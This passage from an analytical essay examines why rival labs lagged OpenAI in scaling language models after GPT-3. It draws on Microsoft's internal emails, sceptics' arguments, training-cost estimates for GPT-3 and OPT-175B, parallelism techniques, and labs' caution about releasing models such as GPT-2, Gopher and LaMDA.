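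Brin's choice of 2017 as the starting point is also harsh. Nobody had published a scaling law for transformers then, and Baidu's study of older networks did not appear until that December. In 2025 he told the students that better algorithms had contributed more than scaling over the previous decade, and described computing power as the dessert after the main course. His regret about not buying more computers therefore doesn't imply that he accepted the strong form of the scaling hypothesis.

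### What Microsoft's executives wrote at the time

Luan and Brin were both speaking years later, when it was clear that OpenAI had been right. Lawsuits have since made public some emails that Microsoft executives wrote before GPT-3 existed, and these are better evidence of what people believed at the time.

Microsoft's executives were unsure about OpenAI at first. In emails from August 2017 to January 2018, they discussed a request from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for discounts worth hundreds of millions of dollars on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. OpenAI was then spending heavily on a system to play the video game *Dota 2*, according to Sherwood News, which described the emails released as evidence in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that OpenAI was recruiting well and quickly gaining credibility,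 but doubted that its goodwill alone was worth the price, according to Windows Central.

OpenAI was asking for help with a game and had not yet published even GPT-1, so the emails do not show a refusal to believe in large language models. The selection of emails may also be slanted. GeekWire warned that the lawsuit exhibits were a partial record chosen to support Musk's claims.

By June 2019 Scott had become much more worried. *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email exchange about how far Microsoft had fallen behind, began with a message from Scott to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates. Scott wrote that he had been highly dismissive of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing at games. "That was a mistake," he added. The labs had since used the infrastructure they built for games to train language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

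His main example was BERT-large, Google's language model with 340 million parameters. Google had published the design, but Microsoft took about six months to train a copy because its infrastructure was inadequate. Google had the model at least six months before Microsoft started, so it had a year to put BERT into its products and start on larger models before Microsoft had trained its first copy. Scott could already see the effect in Microsoft's measurements of Google Search, which had just improved by 10 percentage points on one test of question answering.

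Scott thought Microsoft had very good machine learning researchers, but that the core deep learning teams within its larger groups were very small and had long been limited in their ambitions. He thought that even with more resources, these teams would have to learn to work at a larger scale, and he estimated that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in this respect.

Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, presented the exchange as a sign of how much Microsoft's rivals had frightened it. The exchange is also evidence that a company's beliefs can affect what it is later able to do. Microsoft had plenty of money and data centers, but by 2019 it lacked the infrastructure and experience to train a large model quickly, partly because its leaders had not taken such models seriously.

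Microsoft then moved quickly. Nadella replied that the email explained why he wanted "to do this", apparently meaning a deal with OpenAI, and why Microsoft would make sure its infrastructure staff delivered. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the following month. Eight months after the email, it announced Turing-NLG, with 50 times as many parameters as BERT-large. Either Scott had overstated the gap, or a company with Microsoft's resources could close much of it in under a year once its leaders decided to.

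Scott had some reason to overstate it, because he was making the case for an expensive partnership. The email became public in the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google, in a version that Quartz described as heavily redacted. But he was writing privately to people who could check his facts, and he admitted his own error almost a year before GPT-3 gave anyone a reason to claim foresight.

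The email also gives some reason to doubt that Google was slow. In June 2019 Scott, a senior executive at a major rival, thought Google was well ahead in scale and was already using large language models to improve its products. Google Brain's practical outlook, which Branwen saw as a weakness, alarmed him.

### What the sceptics argued

Some people outside the labs accepted that scaling worked but doubted it would lead very far. A common argument between 2018 and 2021 was that training would become too expensive. If training compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI had estimated in 2018, a single run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025. No company could pay that, so growth would have to stop, and unless AGI came first, interest and funding would collapse in another "AI winter".

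The arithmetic is right if the trend is right. Five years contain about 17.6 doublings of 3.4 months each, which would multiply Jones's $5 million estimate for GPT-3 by roughly 205,000:

$5 million × 2^(60/3.4) ≈ $1 trillion

Cheaper chips would reduce this cost, but not enough to make it affordable. The weak point of the calculation was the trend it assumed. With a doubling time of six to ten months, which fits later estimates better, the same calculation gives between $320 million and $5 billion for 2025, and companies as rich as Google could pay that.

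Even if the trend had been right, the argument would have been a poor reason to avoid the next training run. It implied that growth would end before 2025, not that a model of GPT-3's size, or one ten times larger, was too expensive in 2020. Someone who accepted the argument could reasonably have doubted that scaling would reach AGI and still have approved a run costing tens of millions of dollars.

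In the discussion under Jones's post, a reader raised another doubt, asking whether there was at least a 30 percent chance that Google was right for the next five years. The reader argued that running the AI methods of 1997 on far more computers would have improved them, but perhaps not enough to be worth the money. The same might be true of current methods, and competitors would eventually catch up with whoever paid first. The reply was that even so, it would be foolish not to spend $1 billion on the remaining 70 percent chance of being first with a technology worth $1 trillion.

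The reply has some force. If the first company could earn $1 trillion, spending $1 billion would be worthwhile at odds of one in a thousand, so a careful executive needed a reason beyond long odds to decline. The reader's better point was that being first might be worth much less than $1 trillion if rivals could copy the result within a year or two. This was a reasonable concern, since several labs matched GPT-3's compute within two years.

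The most careful sceptical argument was about what a lower loss is good for. The blogger nostalgebraist, writing as nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, broke the case for scaling into four claims:

- Loss will keep falling as labs add compute and data.
- It might go on falling until a model has learned every pattern there is in text.
- A model that had learned every such pattern would have most human abilities, since text includes textbooks, translations and arguments between experts.
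- Each affordable increase in scale makes models noticeably smarter.

The essay accepted every claim except the last. Scaling would matter soon if models became noticeably smarter with ten times the compute. But if that took a hundred successive tenfold increases, nobody would ever see the result, even if the other claims were all true. The abilities people cared about might also depend on the last improvements in loss, which would be too small to measure.

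Believers in scaling said GPT-3 was clearly smarter than GPT-2, but according to nost, the tests couldn't establish this. In a few-shot test, a model has to work out the task from the prompt and then do it. It may fail only because it misunderstood the prompt, in which case the test understates its ability. But larger models are also better at understanding prompts, so part of their higher score may come from that and not from being better at the task. Branwen and others may therefore have overestimated how fast ability grew with scale.

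The essay compared this with testing an animal by putting food at the end of a maze, which gives it a clear reason to show what it can do. The nearest equivalent for a language model is fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on the task itself. Fine-tuned BERT-large did about as well on most tasks as GPT-3 did with prompts, although BERT-large was 500 times smaller. nost thought nobody knew whether GPT-3 was far more capable than its published scores indicated or the extra size had added very little.

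People at Google had particular reason to find this persuasive. They usually fine-tuned BERT and T5 for each task, and on SuperGLUE the best fine-tuned model was far ahead of GPT-3. By that standard, OpenAI had used far more compute to get a worse result. GPT-3 had the advantage of not needing fine-tuning, but the SuperGLUE scores did not reflect it.

A cautious lab with its own large model could also have tested this doubt. When nostalgebraist published the July 2021 draft that November, a correction noted that a March 2021 paper had already described a suitable method. The method let GPT models perform about as well as BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE, though nostalgebraist knew of no such results for a model as large as GPT-3.

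The essay predicted that larger models would be very useful but "banal", and that they would not be smart in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. Later models proved that wrong, though they had better training methods as well as more compute. By November 2021, nostalgebraist no longer endorsed some of the draft's claims.

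## What it cost to go early and what waiting saved

Even a lab that fully believed in scaling in 2020 had a reason to wait, because a model like GPT-3 would be cheaper to train later. Ben Cottier estimates that the final training run for OPT-175B, Meta's copy of GPT-3, cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's. Whether such a saving justified waiting depends on what the money paid for and what a lab gave up by not having the model sooner.

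### Dividing one model among a thousand chips

GPT-3 was far too large for a single chip. Its 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the usual training method also keeps two running averages for every parameter. Meta's team stored those averages at four bytes each, so its copy needed about 1.75 terabytes before it processed any text. That would fill 22 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100 chips, the successors to the V100.

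Speed was as much of a problem as memory. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) estimated that a single V100 would take 288 years to train GPT-3. The team, from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft, explained how to combine three ways of dividing the work among GPUs.

Data parallelism gives every worker a copy of the model and a different part of each batch of text. After each batch, the workers pool the adjustments they calculated so the copies stay identical. This usually works well, but each worker needs enough memory for the whole model, and there can't be more workers than text samples in a batch.

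Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer among several chips. Much of a transformer layer consists of multiplying the data by a large table of numbers, applying a simple function to each result, and multiplying by a second table. Engineers split the first table by columns, so each chip can multiply by its own columns and apply the function without exchanging data. They split the second table by rows to match, and the chips then add up their partial results. The attention part of the layer divides in a similar way.

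When each layer of a model is split across several GPUs, they must combine results twice per layer as the model makes predictions and twice more as they calculate how to adjust its weights. This is practical only over very fast links, such as those inside an eight-GPU server. *Megatron-LM* (2019) used this method alone to train a model with 8.3 billion parameters. On the newer A100 servers, it worked for models with up to about 20 billion parameters, still far fewer than GPT-3 had.

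Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different chips, like stations on an assembly line. Engineers cut each batch into small pieces and feed them through one after another. The later chips have nothing to do until the first piece reaches them, and the earlier ones fall idle as the batch drains out. With p stages and m pieces, the idle time is this fraction of the useful time:

idle fraction = (p − 1) / m

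In one test, Narayanan and colleagues ran the GPT-3 design on 1,536 A100s, enough for 16 copies of the model at 96 chips each. They recommend using tensor parallelism within a server of eight chips and pipelines between servers. On that rule, each copy spans 12 servers, each holding 8 of the model's 96 layers. Every copy processes 96 text samples from each batch, one at a time, so under the simplest schedule the chips' idle time is 11/96, or about 11 percent, of their computing time. The team also devised a schedule that gives each chip two or more separate groups of layers. Using two groups halves the idle time but doubles the data the chips send each other.

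A poor combination of these methods could halve training speed. The team also compared its system with ZeRO-3, a method in Microsoft's DeepSpeed library that spreads a model's stored numbers across the workers. With 384 chips, the team's system would have taken 84 days to train GPT-3, and ZeRO-3 would have taken 90. With 1,536 chips, the team's system would have taken 23 days and ZeRO-3 74. The test was somewhat unfair to ZeRO-3, because engineers can combine it with tensor parallelism, but it shows how much time a lab could lose by buying more chips without knowing how to divide the work among them.

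OpenAI had not published its GPT-3 training software, so at first other labs had to write their own or adapt free tools made for smaller models, such as Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. In April 2021, Narayanan and colleagues added pipeline parallelism and their other improvements to Megatron-LM. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) describes how Microsoft and Nvidia combined the two tools to train a model three times the size of GPT-3.

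AI21 Labs, Meta and EleutherAI also used the Megatron-LM code. Sid Black of EleutherAI told Cottier that Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed were frustrating to work with and slow to extend, but that Megatron-LM was very fast and he was glad to have both. Free software therefore made it easier to train large models, but labs still needed good engineers.

### Thirty-three days of computing in nine weeks

Meta's account of OPT-175B is the most detailed public record of a training run of this kind. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta announced that it would release all its development notes, including the full logbook. The engineers who took turns keeping the run going wrote the 114-page logbook.

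Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) trained OPT on 992 A100s. Over two months, hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 servers. They estimated that the system also restarted itself more than 70 times, which brings the total to about one restart every 14 hours. For each manual restart, engineers had to run tests to find the faulty machines, remove them, and resume from the last saved copy of the model.

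The model was also unstable. At times the loss shot up instead of falling, and the team had to restart from an earlier saved copy with smaller adjustments. They tried a simpler training method but switched back when progress soon stalled. They moved to a newer version of Megatron mid-run. Before the run began, they had dropped parts of their text collection because these seemed to make even a 1.3-billion-parameter model less stable.

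According to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, which draw on the logbook, the team also lost time when a bug in its tensor parallelism ruined some early tuning runs. It abandoned one attempt at full scale and started again with different settings. Settings that worked on small models did not always work on large ones, and the team had no time to search for better ones at full size, so it stayed as close as it could to what other labs had published.

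Training lasted 63 days, from November 5, 2021, to January 6, 2022, according to *OPT-175B*, a page of technical notes on the run. At the speed Meta reported, the chips needed about 33 days to do the arithmetic, so they were doing useful work for 52 percent of the 63 days, or 59 percent of the 56 days that Zhang has mentioned elsewhere. The 33 days in Cottier's study is therefore only the computing time, and a manager planning a similar run would have had to reserve the chips for about twice as long.

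Cottier counts 25 people on the core team for GPT-3 and 11 on the core team for OPT-175B, though he says the counts could be off by about half in either direction. He estimates that it took 92 days from the start of the project to produce a trained model for GPT-3 and 78 days for OPT-175B. These were small teams and short projects for companies with thousands of engineers, but few engineers had the right experience. Rethink Priorities estimates that a core team needed at least two years of collective experience in training models with billions of parameters, including skill in making training runs efficient and finding faults in them. In May 2020, only the handful of labs that had already trained such models had people with that experience.

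### Two estimates of the bill

Cottier's estimates cover the cost of computing. The ranges in the table are his 90 percent intervals, and the last two columns are calculated from his central figures.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B | Saving | Saving per month over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) | $10.3 million | $0.43 million |
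| Whole project, with experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) | $43 million | $1.8 million |

Cottier's figures for OPT agree with the logbook. Meta's engineers wrote that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour, presumably meaning the whole cluster. At that rate, 33 days would cost $2.0 million, close to Cottier's figure for the final run. The team had 1,024 chips for three months, which would cost about $5.5 million, close to his figure for the project. The 63 days the run actually took would cost $3.8 million, so failures and restarts nearly doubled its cost.

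The GPT-3 figures are much less certain. OpenAI has not published its costs, and Cottier reached $49 million by assuming that a project uses about three times as much computing as its final run, with a range of two to five, rather than by adding up known experiments. Three times $12 million is $36 million, so the higher central estimate is probably an average over a wide range that includes some very high costs.

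*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) put the hardware cost of GPT-3's entire development at $4 million, far below Cottier's 2022 estimate. The 2022 study applied a discount to the price of renting chips, while the 2024 study started from the purchase price and counted only the value the chips lost while in use. It assumed that a chip loses 28 percent of its value in a year as better ones appear, so a project that uses a chip for a month is charged only a small part of its price.

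Renting usually looks more expensive than owning by this method, but only about twice as expensive on average, so the choice of method doesn't explain a twelvefold gap. For a company that already owned its chips, the later figure is probably the better guide, since the team studied hardware prices in more detail. A company without chips faced a larger obstacle than either figure suggests. Cottier and colleagues found that buying the hardware for a large run costs ten to a hundred times as much as using it for that run.

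Salaries added a few million dollars. The 2022 study estimated labor at $1.7 million for a typical project, excluding benefits and recruiting. In the 2024 study, staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the total cost for the four models it covered, which implies roughly $2 million to $4 million for GPT-3. The two studies' labor estimates are fairly close, but their chip estimates differ.

### Why the price fell

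Cottier attributes most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run to better chips. The A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, compared with 125 trillion for the V100, yet Google Cloud charged similar prices for the two when he compared them in 2022. The A100 also came with up to 80 gigabytes of memory instead of 32, so a model could fit on fewer chips, which reduced the data sent between them.

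Labs also learned to keep the chips busier. Cottier cites reported figures of 21 percent of peak speed for GPT-3 and 47 percent for OPT-175B. He warns that labs measure this differently, and Meta's figure for OPT-175B seems to count arithmetic that the chips repeated to save memory. Without the repeats, it would be about 35 percent. Faster and busier chips together explain a four- to sixfold fall in cost, and most of the rest may come from assumptions about discounts.

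Published know-how should have saved money on experiments as well. Zhang and colleagues largely copied GPT-3's design and settings, which OpenAI had to find for itself. Cottier's numbers don't show how much this saved, because he applied the same threefold allowance for experiments to both projects. If OpenAI had more failed attempts than Meta, he understated the difference in cost.

### The price of each month

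If a lab could train the model now or for less money later, going early paid only if

value of having the model per month × months of delay > cost now − cost later

By Cottier's central figures, having the model early had to be worth at least $0.4 million a month to justify the final run, or $1.8 million a month to justify the whole project. Counting interest at 10 percent a year on the postponed payment raises the saving on the project only slightly, from $43 million to about $44 million.

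These averages hide how the saving was spread over the two years. Narayanan and colleagues calculated in April 2021 that 1,024 A100s could train GPT-3 in 34 days. At the hourly rate Meta paid later that year, this would have cost about $2 million, hardly more than Cottier's figure for OPT-175B. A lab that waited for the first 11 months therefore saved about $10 million on the run, or $0.9 million a month. One that waited another year saved almost nothing more. In practice, the chip shortage may have made a thousand A100s hard to get in the spring of 2021, and a first attempt with the new software would have had its own failures. But a lab could hardly cite falling chip prices as its reason for waiting from mid-2021 to 2022. (A further saving came in March 2022, when DeepMind showed how to get the same loss with about a third of the compute.)

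Even the higher figure, a saving of $1.8 million a month, was tiny for the largest companies. It comes to about $21 million a year, or roughly a tenth of 1 percent of what Alphabet, Facebook (now Meta) or Microsoft spent on research and development. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $27.6 billion in 2020 and Facebook spent $18.4 billion. Microsoft spent $19.3 billion in the year to June 2020. If the 2024 estimate is right, waiting could have saved at most $4 million on hardware, or less than $0.2 million a month.

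AI21 Labs, a startup, had reportedly raised $34.5 million before it announced Jurassic-1 in August 2021. At GPT-3's original cost, the final training run alone would have used a third of that, and AI21 could not have afforded the whole project. Waiting for cheaper chips and free software was probably the only way it could have trained such a model. But it did so several months before Meta, which had far more money, started training its own, so cost is a poor explanation for Meta's delay.

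It is harder to say whether a model like GPT-3 would have earned $1.8 million a month, because OpenAI did not publish its API revenue. But we can use its prices to estimate how much text a competitor would have had to sell. Rethink Priorities calculated in 2022 that 150 million words from GPT-3 cost a customer about $4,000. Generating as many words with BLOOM, an openly available model of similar size, cost about $240 in computing. A lab that charged OpenAI's price and kept the difference would have needed to sell about 0.6 billion words a day to earn $0.43 million a month, and 2.4 billion a day to earn $1.8 million.

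In March 2021, OpenAI said that its API was producing 4.5 billion words a day. At those prices, that would have been more than enough, but OpenAI also sold access to smaller, cheaper models, some of the use may have been free or discounted, and a second supplier would have had to share the market. Nobody outside OpenAI could have seen even this evidence until the API had been running for some months. On revenue alone, a manager in mid-2020 could reasonably have judged that the project would lose money, though not enough to matter to Google.

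### The value of finding out first

The calculation so far assumes that a lab knew what the model would be worth. When it doesn't know, waiting has a further advantage, which the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck analyzed in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). If a company can postpone an investment but can't reverse it, going ahead gives up the chance to wait for better information. A project may therefore be worth delaying even if its expected returns slightly exceed its costs.

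Suppose a run costs $49 million, and the resulting model is equally likely to be worth $120 million (a figure invented for illustration) or nothing. A lab that goes ahead at once gains an average of $60 million minus $49 million, or $11 million, so the run looks worthwhile. If the lab can instead wait a year and find out which case is true, it will pay for the run only if the model would be worth $120 million. Its average gain is then half of $71 million, or $35.5 million, even if the price of the run hasn't fallen.

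Waiting is better by $24.5 million in this example, unless having the model a year earlier is valuable. The early lab benefits from the extra year only if the model works, so the year would have to be worth $49 million in that case to make up the difference. That is over $4 million a month, more than twice the figure from falling prices alone. This is the strongest economic argument for caution before May 2020, when nobody had yet shown what a model of that size could do.

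The argument for waiting works only if the information arrives in the meantime, and here it could arrive only if someone trained the model. A lab that waited was relying on another lab to pay for the demonstration, which economists call free-riding. If every lab had waited for proof, none would have received any, even if each decision looked sensible on its own.

OpenAI paid to show that the scaling curve held at 175 billion parameters, and its competitors learned this for free from the GPT-3 paper, which also listed the number and width of the layers, the learning rates and the batch sizes. Later entrants also benefited from Nvidia's and Microsoft's software. Meta's cheap run is good evidence of how much a follower could save, but we can infer little from it about what the same approach would have cost if nobody had gone first.

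After GPT-3 appeared, labs had much less to gain by waiting to build a model of the same size. GPT-3 had resolved the main technical uncertainty, and its API let potential customers test what the model was good for. The remaining doubts were commercial, and another year would have reduced them mainly if competitors could observe OpenAI's sales. The technical uncertainty remained for a model ten or a hundred times larger, so each lab again had a reason to let another go first. This may have contributed to the lack of much larger training runs in 2021, but there is no direct evidence that any lab reasoned this way.

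A lab can also buy information instead of waiting for it. OpenAI's seven smaller models together used a seventh of the largest model's compute, so they would have cost about $1.7 million by Cottier's higher estimate. A company that followed Dixit and Pindyck's reasoning would have paid for trials like these before deciding on the full run. The option to wait is therefore a much better reason to postpone the largest payment than to do nothing.

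### What the monthly figure leaves out

The calculation counts experiments and failed runs only as an expense, although people learn from them. Rethink Priorities gives an idea of what that learning is worth. It estimates that in 2022, with a computing budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven labs had the people and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With about $10 million, four people with two years of collective experience on models of at least a billion parameters could have done it, because the larger budget would have covered more mistakes and less efficient training.

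These figures are rough, with intervals of $0.5–5 million and $3–30 million, and part of the difference comes from owning chips instead of renting them. Still, they suggest that an experienced, well-equipped lab could save up to $8 million on one model of GPT-3's size, nearly as much as two years of waiting saved on the final run. The experienced lab also saves again on its next model, and saves more if that model costs more. A lab that waits gets cheaper chips but still has to train its staff.

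A follower can avoid some of this by hiring experienced people or using published software. But Meta's logbook shows that its engineers still had to work out a lot for themselves at the end of 2021, even with GPT-3's settings, Nvidia's code and better chips. Microsoft had earlier run into the same problem when it copied BERT.

The comparison also assumes that Meta ended up with the same product. Zhang and colleagues found that OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on most tests when the prompt contained no examples, but tended to do worse when it contained some. After readers told Cottier that people who had used both models found OPT much worse, he wrote that he would probably no longer classify it as a successful replication. OPT may therefore have cost less partly because it was a weaker model. A company that wanted a model as capable as GPT-3 would have saved less by waiting than the table suggests.

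Perhaps the most serious omission is that the largest training runs were getting more expensive. Cottier and colleagues found that the hardware and energy cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, or nearly sixfold over two years. A lab that waited until 2022 could train a GPT-3-sized model for about a seventh of the 2020 cost, but by then Google had PaLM, which used eight times as much compute.

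The value of a head start depended on how long it lasted. DeepMind had a larger model than GPT-3 within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, although customers couldn't use it, and AI21 was selling access to a similar one by August 2021. A lab that expected rivals to catch up that quickly could not count on years of high profits from being first. But it would still have experienced engineers, working software and paying customers when it trained its next model.

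## Holding models back: caution about release

DeepMind kept Gopher to itself for a year, so it gained experience from training the model but no customers. After training a model, a lab still has to decide whether to publish a paper, whether to share the weights (the trained parameters, which others can use to run the model) and whether to sell access. A late announcement may therefore reflect caution about release rather than a slow start.

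### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the company released only a version with 117 million. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that few would and that the field would use the time to discuss the risks.

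In May OpenAI adopted "staged release", publishing progressively larger versions of GPT-2 while it watched how people used them. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* warned that misuse of the third version could change the plan. The table uses OpenAI's revised parameter counts, which are slightly higher than its original ones. The last column shows how credible people found each model's text in a Cornell University survey.

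| 2019 | Largest version released (parameters) | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI felt more comfortable releasing the 1.5B model because its text was only slightly more credible than that of the next smaller model. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* also reported no strong evidence of misuse, though researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

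Some researchers considered the policy a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review. Shevlane, in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis based on interviews with AI researchers, found that competition also influenced the policy. In January 2019, OpenAI staff read a Google post that described a similar model and listed writing long, realistic articles as one possible use. They expected Google to release its work in the usual way and wanted to frame the discussion first.

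The policy gained only a little time. Shevlane estimates that a malicious user could have downloaded a comparable model within four to seven months. Reproducing GPT-2 cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 in rented computing, and a team at Google's cloud service was keen to help researchers do it for free. A group from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI took less than two months to build Grover, a similar model that specialized in fake news. The group withheld the largest version from the public, but its lead author gave it to researchers who emailed him. He thought secrecy was the greater danger because it kept researchers from developing defenses.

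OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 withheld almost no information about scaling. The first GPT-2 paper gave the sizes and test scores of all four models, so any lab that wanted to build a larger one could start at once. OpenAI's worries didn't stop it from building a larger one itself. If Cottier is right that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, OpenAI had trained a model more than 100 times the size of the largest GPT-2 model before it released that model.

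### A deliberately dull paper

With GPT-3, OpenAI held back the paper as well. An employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron said that the model "existed for a long time before the paper came out" and that OpenAI had delayed publication because of concerns about AGI. Cameron did not specify the concerns, but a common one is that AI will become very capable before researchers know how to make it safe.

The team also tried not to attract attention. Cameron described what they wrote as "a really big, dull paper", packed with graphs and analysis. It played down examples of GPT-3's writing, which would have shown most readers what the model could do. The team was tense during the delay because another lab could have published first. Cameron thought that a few months made little difference anyway.

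Cottier estimates the delay in publishing the GPT-3 paper at about four months. He guesses that the paper appeared seven months after training ended and that testing the model and writing the paper needed only three. If OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, as Patterson and colleagues say, allowing the same three months leaves a delay of at most two months. Cameron remembered that OpenAI had built an internal service for trying out its larger models by about January 2020, which fits Cottier's earlier training date better but isn't conclusive.

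OpenAI's own API soon drew attention to GPT-3, despite the effort to avoid it. Google searches for GPT-3 peaked in the week of July 19, 2020, after early users of the API began posting their results. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, told Shevlane that OpenAI's demonstration of scaling was "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done". OpenAI kept control of GPT-3's weights so that it could monitor and block misuse, but Leahy worried more about the news that scaling worked, which OpenAI could not contain by controlling the weights.

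Other labs couldn't respond to GPT-3 until they saw the result in May 2020. If Cottier's estimate is right, OpenAI's caution accounts for about four months of the field's delay in following GPT-3, and the other labs were not responsible for those months.

### Gopher, Meena and LaMDA

DeepMind waited longer, publishing the Gopher paper 12 months after it finished training the model. Cottier, again allowing three months for testing and writing, estimates that it could have published nine months sooner. Geoffrey Irving told him that DeepMind had withheld Gopher's code, data and weights to limit the spread of "objects that can cause harm if not aligned further". Cottier suspects that the paper was late for the same reason, but Irving's explanation covered only the code, data and weights. DeepMind published a long study of the ethical and social risks of language models on the same day as the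 Gopher paper, so it may have spent some of the year on that work.

Google described its chatbots fairly promptly but didn't let the public use them. When it presented Meena in January 2020, it said it was not yet offering a demonstration because making the model safe and unbiased was difficult. It announced LaMDA in May 2021 but did not offer the general public a chatbot based on it until March 2023, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

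Iulia Turc, the former Google engineer, told Cottier that ethical concerns were the main reason Google withheld its language models, including LaMDA. She knew this could sound like public relations but thought everyone in her management chain was genuinely worried about generative models falling into the wrong hands. Sergey Brin later gave the reason that chatbots say dumb things. The two explanations are compatible, since a false or offensive answer from a Google product could harm both its users and Google's reputation.

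Google was more careful with some models than others. In October 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the largest GPT-2, Google let anyone download the much larger T5, and it later released the Switch Transformer. Engineers mostly used these models for narrower tasks, whereas Meena and LaMDA were built to talk to people about anything. Google seems to have worried more about what a model might say in public than about how large it was.

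### The case against very large models

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues criticized the size of language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Bender is a linguist, and Gebru had been one of the leaders of Google's AI ethics team. They argued that text scraped from the web over-represents the views of the people who dominate it, and that the datasets had become too large for anyone to examine properly. They also objected that training used a lot of energy, and that the people most exposed to the environmental damage were unlikely to benefit. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings together likely words without reference to meaning, so readers may see a meaning in fluent text that nobody put there.

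Bender, Gebru and colleagues wanted labs to weigh these costs before building a model and to spend more on choosing and documenting their data. Unlike OpenAI's fears about GPT-2, which were a reason to restrict access to a model after training it, these arguments were a reason not to train one. An executive who accepted them might well have refused to pay for a larger run.

Google managers objected to the paper before it appeared and asked Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of the Google employees. She left in December 2020. VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3* reported that Google had fired her, partly over the paper. Google said that it had accepted her resignation and that the paper had ignored relevant research, such as work on making models more efficient.

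The dispute made the risks of large models a public problem for Google, but there is little sign that the company trained less as a result. It announced LaMDA two months after Bender, Gebru and colleagues presented their paper in March 2021, and PaLM about a year later. The criticism also came too late to explain any hesitation in the summer of 2020. If it changed anything, it probably made Google more nervous about letting the public use its models.

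### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

EleutherAI, by contrast, initially wanted to give its models away. Its *Why release a large language model* argued that well-funded groups were already building such models, so trying to keep them from bad actors was futile and it was better to let everyone study them. But a participant has claimed that some members stopped at 20 billion parameters partly to avoid speeding up a race.

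Leahy's alarm about GPT-3 makes this believable for some members. But the group had wanted a much larger model. VentureBeat reported that the group hoped to finish one similar to GPT-3 as early as August 2021. One member wrote on Twitter that they had repeatedly asked Google for enough chips to train a 100-billion-parameter model and had not got them. In April 2021 Leahy told Shevlane that hundreds of processors ordered by CoreWeave, the company donating the computing, were not arriving because of the chip shortage.

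Fear of a race better explains why EleutherAI did not try again after releasing its 20-billion-parameter model in February 2022, though there were other reasons too. According to EleutherAI, several leaders left for other jobs, and it was hard to keep volunteers whose skills were worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year elsewhere. By the end of 2022 other groups had released larger models, including one the size of GPT-3, so members felt free to do the research they had wanted a model for. EleutherAI's model took only about 15 percent of GPT-3's compute, so the group's restraint can't explain the lack of runs many times larger than GPT-3.

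### Whether fear of release reduced training

Caution about release explains much of the delay in announcements. Cottier estimates that nine of the 19 months between the GPT-3 and Gopher papers passed because DeepMind was slow to publish a model it already had.

Caution about release doesn't explain why no lab disclosed a run far larger than GPT-3's until PaLM, 22 months after the GPT-3 paper. The publication delays that Cottier identified were all shorter than a year. If a lab had secretly finished a run ten times the size of GPT-3's in 2020 or early 2021, it would probably have said so by now, and no such run has come to light.

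Fear of release could still have affected labs' earlier decisions about what to train. If a company never expects to sell or use a model, only the research value can justify its cost. Turc told Cottier that Google was very skeptical of putting generative models even into its own internal products. A Google researcher who asked for thousands of chips in 2020 would therefore have found it hard to promise a product in return. The same reluctance may have made it easier to get support for models like BERT and T5, which Google could use without offering the public a chatbot.

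The compute figures give little support to the idea that caution about release slowed scaling. The labs most reluctant to release their models trained some of the largest ones. Gopher and LaMDA each took more compute than GPT-3, and PaLM took about eight times as much. AI21 Labs, which sold access to its model, and Meta, which gave its weights to researchers, only matched GPT-3's compute. This comparison is biased, because Google and DeepMind also had far more computing power than a startup like AI21. But withholding Meena didn't stop Google from training bigger models. PaLM came 27 months later and took about 23 times Meena's compute, which is a doubling about every six months.

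If fear of release had been holding back training, Google's runs should have grown much faster once it decided to compete in public after ChatGPT. Gemini Ultra, announced 20 months after PaLM, took at least 12 times as much compute, so the doubling time fell to five and a half months or less. That is somewhat faster growth than before, but ChatGPT had also shown how many people wanted a chatbot and given Google a dangerous rival. Either could have led Google to spend more on training even if its fears about release hadn't changed.

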